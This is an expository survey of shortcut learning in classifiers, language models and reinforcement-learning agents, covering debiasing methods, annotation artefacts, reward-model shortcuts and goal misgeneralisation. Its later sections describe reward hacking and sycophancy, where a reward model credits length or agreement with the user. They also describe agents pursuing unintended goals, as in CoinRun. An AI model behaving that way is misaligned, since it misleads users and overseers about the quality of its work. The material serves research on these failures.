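3. Update the model to reduce the weighted sum of the group losses, and repeat from step 2.

If Group DRO starts with equal weights on two groups whose losses are 0.1 and 2, one update with a step size of η = 1 changes the weights to 0.13 and 0.87. In practice η is much smaller, so the weights change gradually. The group weights have almost no effect once a large model has memorised the training set, so Group DRO needs early stopping or a strong penalty on large model parameters.

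Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson introduced in 2022, needs group labels for only a small held-out set:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way.
2. Freeze every layer except the last.
3. Discard held-out examples until all groups are the same size.
4. Fit a new last layer to the examples that remain.

DFR can succeed only if ordinary training has produced core features that the old last layer underused, as it often does.

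Last-layer retraining has sometimes helped even when the held-out set seemed as unbalanced as the training set. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found no support for their initial hypothesis that the new last layer benefited from finding a maximum-margin solution on features it had not been trained on. The last layer had not reached that solution even after ten times the usual number of steps, and margins predicted accuracy poorly.

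They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples separately in the training and held-out sets. Retraining produced significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced. Better balance also explains the earlier successes. One method used half of the Waterbirds validation set, which is more balanced than the training set. Another, automatic feature reweighting (AFR), weights each held-out example in proportion to e^(−γp), where p is the first model's probability for the correct label. With γ = 5, an example with p = 0.1 gets about 70 times the weight of one with p = 0.95, which in practice favours the minority.

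### Where in the network the shortcut is

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, found that the shortcut is spread throughout the network, even though retraining only the last layer can work. They divided each network into six blocks of layers and trained some blocks on clean data and others on data with a shortcut. They then measured how much of the shortcut's extra error each combination produced on clean test images, and found that no single block accounted for all of it.

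They conclude that shallow layers mostly encode the spurious feature, while deep layers mostly lose the core one. "Shallow" is a loose description, though. A small vision transformer encoded a planted watermark mainly in its second and third blocks, but on CelebA about 60% of the encoding took place in the fifth.

These measurements also help explain why DFR works. When only the last layer learned from clean data, 67% to 88% of the extra error disappeared, so the layers below had kept most of the information about the core feature. But when the layers below learned from clean Waterbirds images, a last layer trained with the shortcut produced almost none of the extra error. Retraining the last layer is therefore a good repair even though much of the problem starts in the layers below. For other adjustments, such as changing the learning rate of particular layers, the best layers to adjust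 depended on the dataset and the architecture.

### Training without any exceptions

Group labels are much less useful when some groups are missing from the training data. Roder and Schweighofer trained models on Waterbirds with and without the two minority groups and measured worst-group accuracy across all four groups.

| Method | Outside information | Trained with minority groups | Trained without them |
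|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| AFR | the first model's errors on held-out data | 78.6% | 22.2% |
| Group DRO | group labels | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| DFR | balanced held-out set | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Background swapping | location of the bird in 287 images | over 92% | 92.2% |

In both remaining groups the background matches the label, so balancing them doesn't stop the background from predicting the label perfectly. Group DRO, DFR and AFR did worse than ordinary training in this setting. Background swapping lost almost no accuracy, because it uses the bird's location to create the missing groups.

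### Several training environments

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, is meant to make a model use only features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. It requires training data from several environments, such as different hospitals or websites, and a record of which environment each example came from. Researchers can use it without knowing what the spurious feature is.

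Suppose the core feature matches the recorded label 80% of the time in each of two equally large environments, while the shortcut matches it 70% of the time in one and 90% in the other. Both match the label 80% of the time in the pooled data, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer the core feature. But the best output size for a feature that matches the label with probability p is log(p/(1 − p)), which is 1.39 for the core feature in both environments. For the shortcut, it is 0.85 in the first environment and 2.20 in the second, so no single output size is best in both.

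The practical version of IRM turns this difference into a penalty. It multiplies all the model's outputs by a number w, fixed at 1, and calculates how the loss R in each environment would change if w changed slightly. Training then minimises

the sum over environments of R + λ·(dR/dw)²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a feature with output ±s, the derivative is s·(1/(1 + e^(−s)) − p). At s = 1.39 this is zero in both environments for the core feature, but +0.14 and −0.14 for the shortcut.

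Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested IRM on book reviews, news articles and film plots, using shortcuts of three origins. In one set of tests, they inserted words that matched the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. When the test data reversed the shortcut, IRM beat ordinary training in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On data like the training set, IRM was 2.2 to 11.7 points worse, because it relied less on a predictor that was useful there.

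These tests suited IRM well because Grunenwald and colleagues made the shortcut's strength vary between environments and trained only a single linear layer on top of a frozen language model, which limited memorisation. They note that earlier studies with naturally occurring environments found little or no consistent benefit from IRM.

Natural environments may not vary the shortcut enough for a penalty to discourage its use. If the shortcut is right 90% of the time in both environments, an output of 2.20 makes its penalty zero. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that when environments do not shift the spurious features differently, even unlimited data may not be enough to identify the invariant features. In one of their models, the amount of data needed is proportional to 1/γ², where γ measures how differently the environments shift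 the spurious features. Halving γ therefore quadruples the data needed, and a few varied environments can be more useful than many similar ones. They also constructed problems in which an exhaustive search would find the core feature but no fast algorithm could, provided that a related search problem is as hard as they assume.

The penalty is another weak point. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) proves that a model relying on spurious features can have a small penalty in similar training environments and a large one in a new environment. Memorisation makes this worse. If a model gives an example an output of 10 in the right direction, that example contributes only about 0.0005 to the derivative, whichever features produced the output. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) calls the IRM problem "doubly underspecified" because a learner sees only some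 of the possible environments and a limited number of examples from each.

CORAL, an older method that makes the statistics of a network's features match across environments, had similar trouble on Waterbirds. In the comparison by Roder and Schweighofer, it reached 78.4% accuracy on the worst group, only 3.5 points above ordinary training, and fell to 22.0% without the minority groups.

### Assuming that the shortcut is easy to learn

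Without group or environment labels, a designer can assume that the network will learn the shortcut first. The best-known method of this kind is Just Train Twice (JTT), which Liu and colleagues published in 2021:

1. Train a model briefly.
2. List the training examples it gets wrong.
3. Train a new model from the beginning, with extra weight on the listed examples.

If the first model has learned mainly the background, most of its errors will be on minority examples. The list of these errors will be less useful if the core feature is also partly easy to learn, as with the staircase functions of Qiu and colleagues.

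In a more elaborate version, Fazla and Hashemi train a first model with increasing weight on the examples it already fits easily, which strengthens its reliance on the shortcut. They then freeze it and add the logarithms of its probabilities to the outputs of a second model during training. Suppose the first model assigns a probability of 0.95 to the label suggested by the background. At the start, a majority example has an influence of 0.05 on the second model's training, and a minority example has an influence of 0.95. If 95% of examples are in the majority, the two groups have equal total influence, even though nobody has labelled the groups.

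One method uses each model's average loss on an example during training to estimate how hard the example's spurious and core features are to learn. It then selects examples whose spurious feature is hard to learn and fills the remaining places from the other examples. An ordinary model trained on the selected 10% of Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 91.9%, compared with 81.2% for a class-balanced model trained on the whole dataset. A model trained on a random subset of the same size, balanced with group labels, reached 92.7%. On this dataset, the method may therefore help mainly by finding a balanced subset without group labels, which fits Hill and colleagues' explanation of last-layer retraining.

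An assumption about the shortcut can provide information even when every training example fits the shortcut. Learning from Failure, a 2020 method by Nam and colleagues, also trains a deliberately biased model, then trains a second model with more weight on the examples the biased one does poorly on. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports that this method reached a worst-group accuracy of 61.5% on a version of Waterbirds in which background and bird type are perfectly correlated, compared with 46.4% for ordinary training. With a 95% correlation, the scores were 79.1% and 64.9%. The method's advantage was about 15 points in both cases, perhaps because some backgrounds are harder to recognise than others, but its own accuracy was almost 18 points lower with the perfect correlation.

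### Finding spurious concepts from gradients

A designer may also have a finished model and no idea which spurious features it uses. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, look for these features in the model's mistakes, using only ordinary class labels on a held-out set:

1. For each class, cut patches from the images that the model assigns to it, and break the model's internal activations on these patches into about ten "concepts", patterns that add up to approximately the original activations.
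2. For each misclassified image, calculate how the activations would have to change to correct the answer. The model's weights stay fixed.
3. Give a high score to concepts that this change adds when the model has missed a member of the class, and removes when it has wrongly assigned an image to the class.
4. Subtract the high-scoring concepts from the activations whenever the model classifies a new image.

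A waterbird misclassified as a landbird still looks like a waterbird, so if the correction adds "sea" to the activations, the model was probably relying on the sea to recognise waterbirds.

On Waterbirds, removing the highest-scoring concepts raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8%, while removing the same number at random gave 43.7%. The highest-scoring concepts were clearly backgrounds, such as dense vegetation and open water. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 43.4% to 53.8%, while random removal averaged 45.4% with a wide spread. The CelebA concepts matched gender only weakly, and many seemed to concern the shape or length of hair. On coloured digits, removing concepts did not consistently improve results and sometimes made them worse, possibly because colour and shape shared the same directions in the network.

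The method runs without labels for the spurious feature, but Vitry and colleagues used the known bird outlines to choose its settings for Waterbirds. They reused those settings on CelebA, so the smaller gain there is the fairer measure of how well it works. The method also needs enough mistakes to analyse, so it would be of little use with a held-out set on which the shortcut always works.

### Models that disagree

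A designer who has none of this information can still train several models that fit the training data and choose between them. Shah and colleagues found that ordinary ensembles help little, because their members tend to rely on the same simple feature. Training a diverse ensemble therefore adds a penalty when the models agree on a set of unlabelled inputs. The designer then inspects the models, or labels a few inputs on which they disagree, and keeps the best one.

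In the three-bit example, the sixteen interpolators form eight pairs whose members disagree on all four unseen inputs. One pair is x3 and the intended rule, x1x2. If training finds that pair, a single label for any unseen input is enough to choose x1x2. The other seven pairs fit the data and disagree just as completely, but none contains the intended rule, so the method still relies on a simplicity bias to find useful alternatives. It also needs unlabelled inputs on which the core and spurious features predict different labels, and someone to make the final choice.

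In 2023, Lee and colleagues and Pagliardini and colleagues each found that ensembles of this kind were more robust to spurious correlations. The recent comparisons by Roder and Schweighofer, Fazla and Hashemi, and Vitry and colleagues did not include these ensembles, so it is unclear how they would rank against the other methods on Waterbirds and CelebA.

### How much the scores depend on tuning

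Many methods that train without group labels still use them to choose settings such as the learning rate or the time to stop. Vitry and colleagues compared their results with the scores that Kirichenko and colleagues had published for three other methods:

| Method | Group labels used | Worst group, Waterbirds | Worst group, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | validation | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Group DRO | training and validation | 91.4% | 88.9% |
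| DFR | validation | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Removing concepts (Vitry and colleagues) | none | 63.8% | 53.8% |

JTT is listed here as a method that needs group labels, although its training procedure never uses them. *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning* (2025) rightly separates methods that use group labels only for tuning from methods that have none at all. Researchers do not always agree on how to classify a method. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) lists the method EIIL as supervised by validation group labels, while Fazla and Hashemi list it as using no group labels.

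Tuning for worst-group accuracy is common. *DDB* (2025), which generates extra training images, chose its settings this way on every dataset, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* also used worst-group accuracy to decide when to stop training.

In their experiments on equal margins, Puli and colleagues tuned the same methods with and without group labels, which gives the best evidence of how much those labels matter for tuning. On CelebA, tuning with group labels improved ordinary training by about 15 points, more than their new losses then added. On Waterbirds, it improved ordinary training by less than 2 points.

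Roder and Schweighofer used ordinary validation accuracy to decide when to stop training. In their tests, Group DRO scored 82.2% on Waterbirds, about 9 points below a published score of 91.4%. Stricter use of group labels could explain part of this gap, but other settings also differed, and *SAGE* (2026) lists a different published score for the same method, 89.9%.

Baseline accuracy also varies between papers. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy without any special method was 45.9% for Vitry and colleagues, who used a smaller network; 74.9% for Roder and Schweighofer; and 81.2% for Fazla and Hashemi, who balanced the classes. These differences are larger than the gains from most methods, so scores from separate papers are a poor basis for ranking methods.

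## Shortcuts in language models

Most of the networks in the earlier experiments learned one task from a dataset made for it. A language model is first trained to predict text in a very broad collection, which is called pretraining. It later learns a particular task from labelled examples (fine-tuning) or from an instruction in the prompt. Pretraining may make core features easier to extract, so the model is less likely to rely on a shortcut, but it may also teach the model shortcuts that no fine-tuning dataset contains.

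### Judging an inference without its premise

Early evidence of shortcuts in language models comes mainly from natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). The answer depends on how the sentences relate, so the hypothesis alone should not reveal it.

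Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier using only the hypothesis as input. It correctly labeled 67% of SNLI, a large dataset of sentence pairs, and about 53% of its successor, MultiNLI. Always guessing the most common label would have scored about 35%.

The clues, called annotation artefacts, came from the paid workers who wrote the hypotheses. Each worker received a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. To contradict a photo caption, workers often used "nobody" or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. For entailments, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". Neutral hypotheses tended to be longer because workers added a cause or a purpose.

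The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the SNLI examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 72.7% on those the classifier got wrong. The gap suggests that the model used the artefacts, but it must have used the premise too, because a model that used only the artefacts would have scored far below 72.7% on the second group.

Deleting the easy examples doesn't solve the problem. If a designer removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a sign of the other two labels. Replacing the workers with language models doesn't solve it either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar artefacts in hypotheses that language models wrote. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses also did better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, so the models may share writing patterns that differ from the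 workers'.

### Word overlap

A model can use both sentences and still take a shortcut. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models answer "entailment" whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. This rule works for many pairs but fails when the premise is "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The doctor paid the actor". They built a test set, HANS, where the rule is right on half the examples. They then fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained Transformer, on MultiNLI and tested it on HANS. BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI.

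| Relation of hypothesis to premise | BERT's accuracy when the rule is right | BERT's accuracy when the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only words from it | 95% | 16% |
| Is an unbroken run of its words | 99% | 4% |
| Is a complete clause or phrase in it | 98% | 16% |

Of the 392,702 training pairs in MultiNLI, 2,158 support the overlap rule and only 261 contradict it. About half of the 261 have a negation in the premise only, so a model can label them correctly with another shortcut, "negation means contradiction". This agrees with the compression account of Marty and colleagues, in which the number of exceptions matters more than the size of the dataset.

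BERT probably had the grammatical knowledge it needed, since earlier tests had shown that it could match verbs with their subjects. Yet it scored 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object. McCoy and colleagues concluded that the training data lacked the examples BERT needed to learn to apply this knowledge to inference. When they added 30,000 examples built like those in HANS, about 8% of the original training set, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to 100%.

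But part of this improvement came from narrower rules. In one experiment, the added examples included passive premises that did not entail the hypothesis but none that did. BERT then misclassified every passive premise that did entail the hypothesis, as if the passive ruled out entailment. On another group's sentences, where overlap also gave the wrong answer, the extra training raised accuracy from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

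### Testing whether a model uses a cue

A cue can predict the label in a dataset without influencing a model trained on it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the search for cues and added a causal test:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data.
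3. A language model edits examples to remove the pattern while preserving the correct answer, and a second language model checks the edit.
4. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls clearly after the edit, the classifier was using the pattern.

They applied this to BERT and to RoBERTa, a model with stronger pretraining. The search found ten cues in MultiNLI, including word overlap and negation. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the premise and "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, multiplied the odds of its label by ten, but neither model relied on it. The table also includes CivilComments, which has a demographic shortcut for toxicity.

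| | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Cues used, out of ten on MultiNLI | 9 | 6 |
| Accuracy on HANS | 52.4% | 74.5% |
| Worst-group accuracy on CivilComments | 59.0% | 55.7% |

Ravuru and Srivastava write that stronger pretraining does not separate group identity from toxicity. They overstate its effect on the overlap rule, which they say it "defeats". The three cues that only BERT used all concerned contradiction, so RoBERTa must still have used the overlap cues, and it scored well below the 97% that expert annotators achieved on HANS.

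Of the 100 edits checked, 94 preserved the correct answer. Edits often removed several cues at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of each cue.

### General-purpose models

Newer language models can attempt the same task from instructions alone. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested eight of them. When the overlap rules gave the wrong answer, GPT-4 scored 100%, 73.5% and 80% on the three kinds of HANS example, far above BERT.

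GPT-4 was weaker on a different cue, negation. Its accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs was 85.6%, but it fell to 54.3% when the hypothesis ended with an irrelevant true statement such as "and green is not red". Negation may not explain the whole drop, because accuracy also fell, to 67.4%, with repeated phrases that contained no negation, such as "red is red".

Asking the models to reason step by step often helped, but not always. It raised GPT-4's score from 80% to 94% on one kind of HANS example but lowered it from 73.5% to 61.3% on another. Yuan and colleagues also report that larger models rely more on shortcuts, which holds for some of their tests with worked examples in the prompt. Without such examples, however, the largest Llama 2 model did better on misleading word sequences than the two smaller ones.

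Sentence structure can also become a cue. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on facts about places, people, organisations and creative works, with a different grammatical pattern for each type of fact. The 13-billion-parameter model recalled 94% of the facts when the prompt used the matching pattern and 40% when it used the pattern for another type of fact. With the matching pattern, replacing key words with their opposites barely affected the answers. The gap was about as large in the 1-billion-parameter model, so the larger model was not clearly less dependent on the pattern.

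The same paper reports gaps in GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, but this evidence is weaker. Nobody outside the companies knows whether those models trained on the relevant data, and Shaib and colleagues call the results speculative. They also counted prompts the model had already answered incorrectly as the unfamiliar patterns, so accuracy on reworded versions of those prompts would tend to be lower even if grammar played no part. They did not test reasoning models.

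### Objects in expected places

Models that take both images and text rely on context much as image classifiers do. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 which things often appear near an object and used an object detector to find photographs with and without those things. They then asked five models whether the object was present.

On everyday photographs, Qwen3.5-9B, the newest of the five, recognised 96.9% of objects that appeared with their strongest cue and 86.4% of objects that appeared without it. When the object was absent, the cue raised the rate of false reports from 0.3% to 6.8%. GPT-4o-mini recognised 88.0% of objects with the cue and 67.6% without it.

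These gaps overstate the effect of a typical cue, because Hosseini and colleagues chose the strongest of up to 32 candidates for each object. An object in an unusual setting may also be smaller or partly hidden. A more direct test hid the object from the model by removing the parts of the image that showed it. Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 35.3% of the pictures with the cue, compared with 15.1% of those without it.

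Telling the models which cue to distrust did not reliably help. A simple classifier trained on the output of an image encoder, the component that turns pictures into features, showed a gap similar to Qwen2-VL's, so at least part of the problem arises before the language model does any reasoning.

### Familiar problems with one condition changed

In 2026 several groups tested recent models on problems that resemble well-known ones but have different answers. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) removed the trick from 30 riddles. In one riddle a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, and solving it only requires counting the days.

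Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 84.9% on the original riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. People did better on the altered riddles, scoring 80.5% compared with 50.5% on the originals. Given the first 40% of a riddle, some models could reproduce much of the rest almost word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. All the models ran without extended reasoning, so the results may understate what they can do.

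A second test grew out of a question that spread online in February 2026: should someone walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away? Most models recommended walking, although the car has to be there. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that a model which answers "drive" may simply prefer the cautious option. They therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removes the hidden constraint and reverses the right answer, and measured

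selectivity = P(cautious choice, constraint present) − P(cautious choice, constraint absent).

A model that always makes the cautious choice correctly answers every question that has a constraint, but its selectivity is zero. The table shows five of the ten models, with differences calculated before rounding.

| | Cautious choice, constraint present | Cautious choice, constraint absent | Selectivity |
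|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

The strongest model matched the human raters, although the raters' score is optimistic because their agreement also determined which questions were in the test. Most models did worst on questions where an object had to be present at the destination, such as the car-wash question. GPT-5.4 chose correctly on these questions only 47% of the time. The results are for model versions available in July 2026, so they don't show whether later models do better.

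Li and colleagues varied the distance in the question from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and tested seven models with public weights. The models' preference for walking to the car wash faded with distance in the same way as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. The constraint only shifted the whole curve towards driving, whereas if it had controlled the decision, the models would have favoured driving to the car wash at every distance. GPT-OSS-120B got the car-wash question right because its preference for walking was weak to begin with. The models had to answer immediately, so these measurements don't show what they would decide after reasoning.

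Models that reason can still respond to the wrong features. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found that irrelevant words influenced whether models trained on other models' reasoning solved a problem directly or repeatedly checked their work. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) reports that leading models score lower on science benchmarks when the test blocks shortcuts to the solution.

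### Having a rule without using it

A model may give a wrong answer because it lacks the intended rule, or because it has the rule but does not apply it. Changing the prompt can help distinguish these cases, because a short instruction is unlikely to teach a model that cars must be at the car wash. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the car-wash question correctly in none of 20 trials when given the question alone. When the prompt made it describe the situation and state the task before answering, it was right in 85% of trials.

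This could have been a general bias towards recommending driving, which only a paired question would reveal. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up on Sonnet 4.6, gives better evidence. With the same kind of prompt, all 100 responses recommended driving and also mentioned the constraint, so the model clearly had the rule. When the experimenters placed the instructions inside a longer prompt from a real product, accuracy fell to between 0% and 30%.

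General reminders do not dependably fix the problem. Li and colleagues tried three prompts on four models, and only one of the twelve combinations produced a statistically reliable improvement in selectivity, of about 4 points. Asking GPT-5.4 to begin by listing the necessary conditions made it more likely to apply constraints that were absent.

The image results may be of the other kind. If the encoder does not clearly represent a hydrant in a warehouse, the language model has no evidence on which to apply its rule, which would explain why warnings in the prompt had little effect.

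### Reward models

A reward model scores a language model's answers. It learns from pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer, and developers then train the language model to get higher scores. If the reward model gives higher scores for length, formatting or agreement with the user rather than for quality, the language model learns to produce those, which is a form of reward hacking.

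Reward models usually treat the difference between two scores as a measure of preference. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Suppose people preferred the longer answer in 70% of the training pairs. A reward model that used only length would fit these pairs best by scoring the longer answer log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, higher than the shorter one. But longer answers are often better because they contain more, so a correlation between length and score does not establish that the model has learned a shortcut.

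A tester can check for a shortcut by having the model score pairs of texts that differ only in the suspected cue. To test for length, the tester pads an answer with repetition. To test for formatting, the tester removes the headings and bullet points but keeps the words. If the padded or formatted versions score clearly higher on average, that is evidence of a shortcut. The tester also needs pairs that differ in correctness but not in the cue, to measure how much weight the model gives to quality.

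To test whether a reward model gives credit for agreeing with the user, a tester scores a correct answer and a wrong one under two prompts, one in which the user favours the correct answer and one in which the user favours the wrong one. Training on pairs of answers does not make scores comparable between prompts, so the tester measures the correct answer's lead within each prompt. If the lead is smaller when the user favours the wrong answer, the reward model gives credit for agreement.

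Ravuru and Srivastava looked for such cues in RewardBench2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected answers. In the safety questions, an apologetic refusal predicted with 100% precision whether an answer was preferred. In the questions that test whether answers stay focused, length and formatting predicted rejection, so a preference for long answers would have lowered a model's score there. In the questions about following precise instructions, no cue passed the statistical tests. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test whether reward models use these cues, and their work on MultiNLI shows that a model can ignore a strongly predictive cue.

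A language model that grades answers can also take a shortcut. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a grading guide that named the hidden constraint, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong on questions where the constraint did not apply. With a guide that contained only the question and the correct answer, it graded all 480 test responses correctly.

### Does pretraining weaken shortcuts or move them?

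Broad pretraining may weaken shortcuts by making core features easier to extract. The improvement on HANS from BERT to RoBERTa and GPT-4 supports this view, as does the high accuracy of recent models on most hidden constraints. Alternatively, pretraining may leave the preference for easy cues in place but shift it to cues that existing tests miss. The altered riddles support this second view, since the shortcut there comes from memorised text.

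*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* draws a distinction that helps to reconcile the two. Some spurious correlations, such as annotation artefacts, come from the way people collect a dataset, and text from other sources gives a model evidence against them. Others exist in the world. Most fire hydrants are on streets, riddles usually have a trick, and walking is usually the sensible way to travel 50 metres. More data from the same world will mostly confirm these patterns, so a model needs to see exceptions or learn to check whether the pattern applies.

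A model that already has broad knowledge can also learn a new cue in later training. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), a language model learned through reinforcement learning when to call a search tool and when to run code. Some of the factual questions in training carried a tag resembling a web index number. When the tag later appeared on maths problems, a measure of unnecessary searching rose by 19.9 points on one test set and 39.2 on another. Code-related tags added to maths problems in training had little effect when they appeared on factual questions. During training, the model had improved on the factual questions but hardly at all on the maths, so it may have learned a cue only where its reward was increasing.

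Pretraining therefore seems to protect a model from a particular shortcut when it supplies both the intended rule and evidence that the shortcut's cue can fail. The evidence does not show that pretraining protects models from shortcuts in general.

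## Wrong goals learned from correct behaviour

An agent (a program that chooses actions) can learn a wrong goal for the same reason that a classifier can learn a wrong rule. Several goals may lead to the same action in every training situation, so good behaviour in training does not show which one the agent has learned. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues something other than the intended goal.

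Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained their agents with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

### A coin that never moved

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10, and nothing else earns a reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The goals "go to the coin" and "go to the right" therefore led to the same reward in every training level, just as x3 and x1x2 give the same labels in the three-bit example.

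In the test, the coin was at a random spot the agent could reach. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, even though the reward had been correct throughout training.

An agent that only runs right will sometimes touch the coin by accident. To allow for this, Langosco and colleagues measured how often their agent would have touched an invisible coin. It touched the real coin more often, so it may not have ignored the coin completely. A later study, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The standard agent did not seek out the coin, and its small lead could have come from avoiding monsters and lava more skilfully. A 59% success rate can therefore be almost entirely accidental.

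When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin in the test, and doing so in more levels helped further. If the training set had its usual size, 2% is about 2,000 levels. Image classifiers often memorise the exceptions in their training data instead of learning from them. The agent may have been less able to do this, because memorising the right moves for 2,000 levels is probably harder than memorising the labels of a few hundred photographs.

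Exceptions to a shortcut also have to differ enough from what it predicts to discourage the model from using it. In a maze game, an agent had to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, presumably because going to the corner still brought it close to the cheese.

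The table shows what happened in the basic version of this maze and in two other games.

| Rewarded goal | Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Reach a yellow diagonal line | One yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | Usually went to the gem (89%) |
| Open chests, using one key for each | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Often collected every key before opening the remaining chests |

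The agent's preference for the yellow gem matches Scimeca and colleagues' finding that image networks tend to rely on colour rather than shape. It is a mistake only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow objects, and the reward didn't specify which. In the game with keys, the agent may learn to collect keys because it finds them more often than it opens chests, so that goal gives more frequent feedback than the real one. This cause doesn't apply to classifiers.

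### Two parts of one agent with different goals

It may be misleading to say that an agent has learned a single goal. The CoinRun agent had two trained parts: an actor that chose the moves, and a critic that estimated future reward and guided the actor's training. Langosco and colleagues showed the critic 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no noticeable difference.

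In a further test, the agent could pass through the wall at the end. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, but the actor ran straight through in all 114 trials in which the agent reached it. The critic had learned to assign high value to being at the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. Correcting the critic might therefore still leave an agent that runs past the coin.

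To define goal misgeneralisation without looking inside the agent, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of its path τ through the test environment. One explanation treats it as pursuing some reward R, and the other as a "device" d that reacts to what is in front of it. Each explanation averages over many candidates, weighted by their prior probabilities η:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R)·η(R), and p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d)·η(d).

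The test classes an agent as misgeneralising its goal if it gets little reward and p_agt is larger than p_dev on average. In a small grid world, the test correctly distinguished paths to the goal's old position from aimless wandering. But Langosco and colleagues scripted those paths themselves, and the calculation becomes impractical when there are many possible goals.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a looser definition that applies to any learning system. The model must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning or a better prompt would make it perform the task well, but its behaviour must fit some other goal. This definition does not require the model to want anything or represent a goal internally.

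### A question with no unknowns

One example used Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The prompt contained ten dialogues in which a user asked for the value of an expression such as x + y − 3, and the computer asked for the value of each unknown before answering. Every expression had exactly two unknowns. Gopher correctly handled new expressions with one or three unknowns, but when there were none, as in 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer.

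Gopher had been prompted to give the value once it knew all the variables. But the rule "ask at least one question, then answer" fitted all ten examples equally well. Gopher could do the arithmetic, so this was not a failure of ability. The examples in the prompt had the same effect as the training levels in CoinRun, although they didn't change the model's weights.

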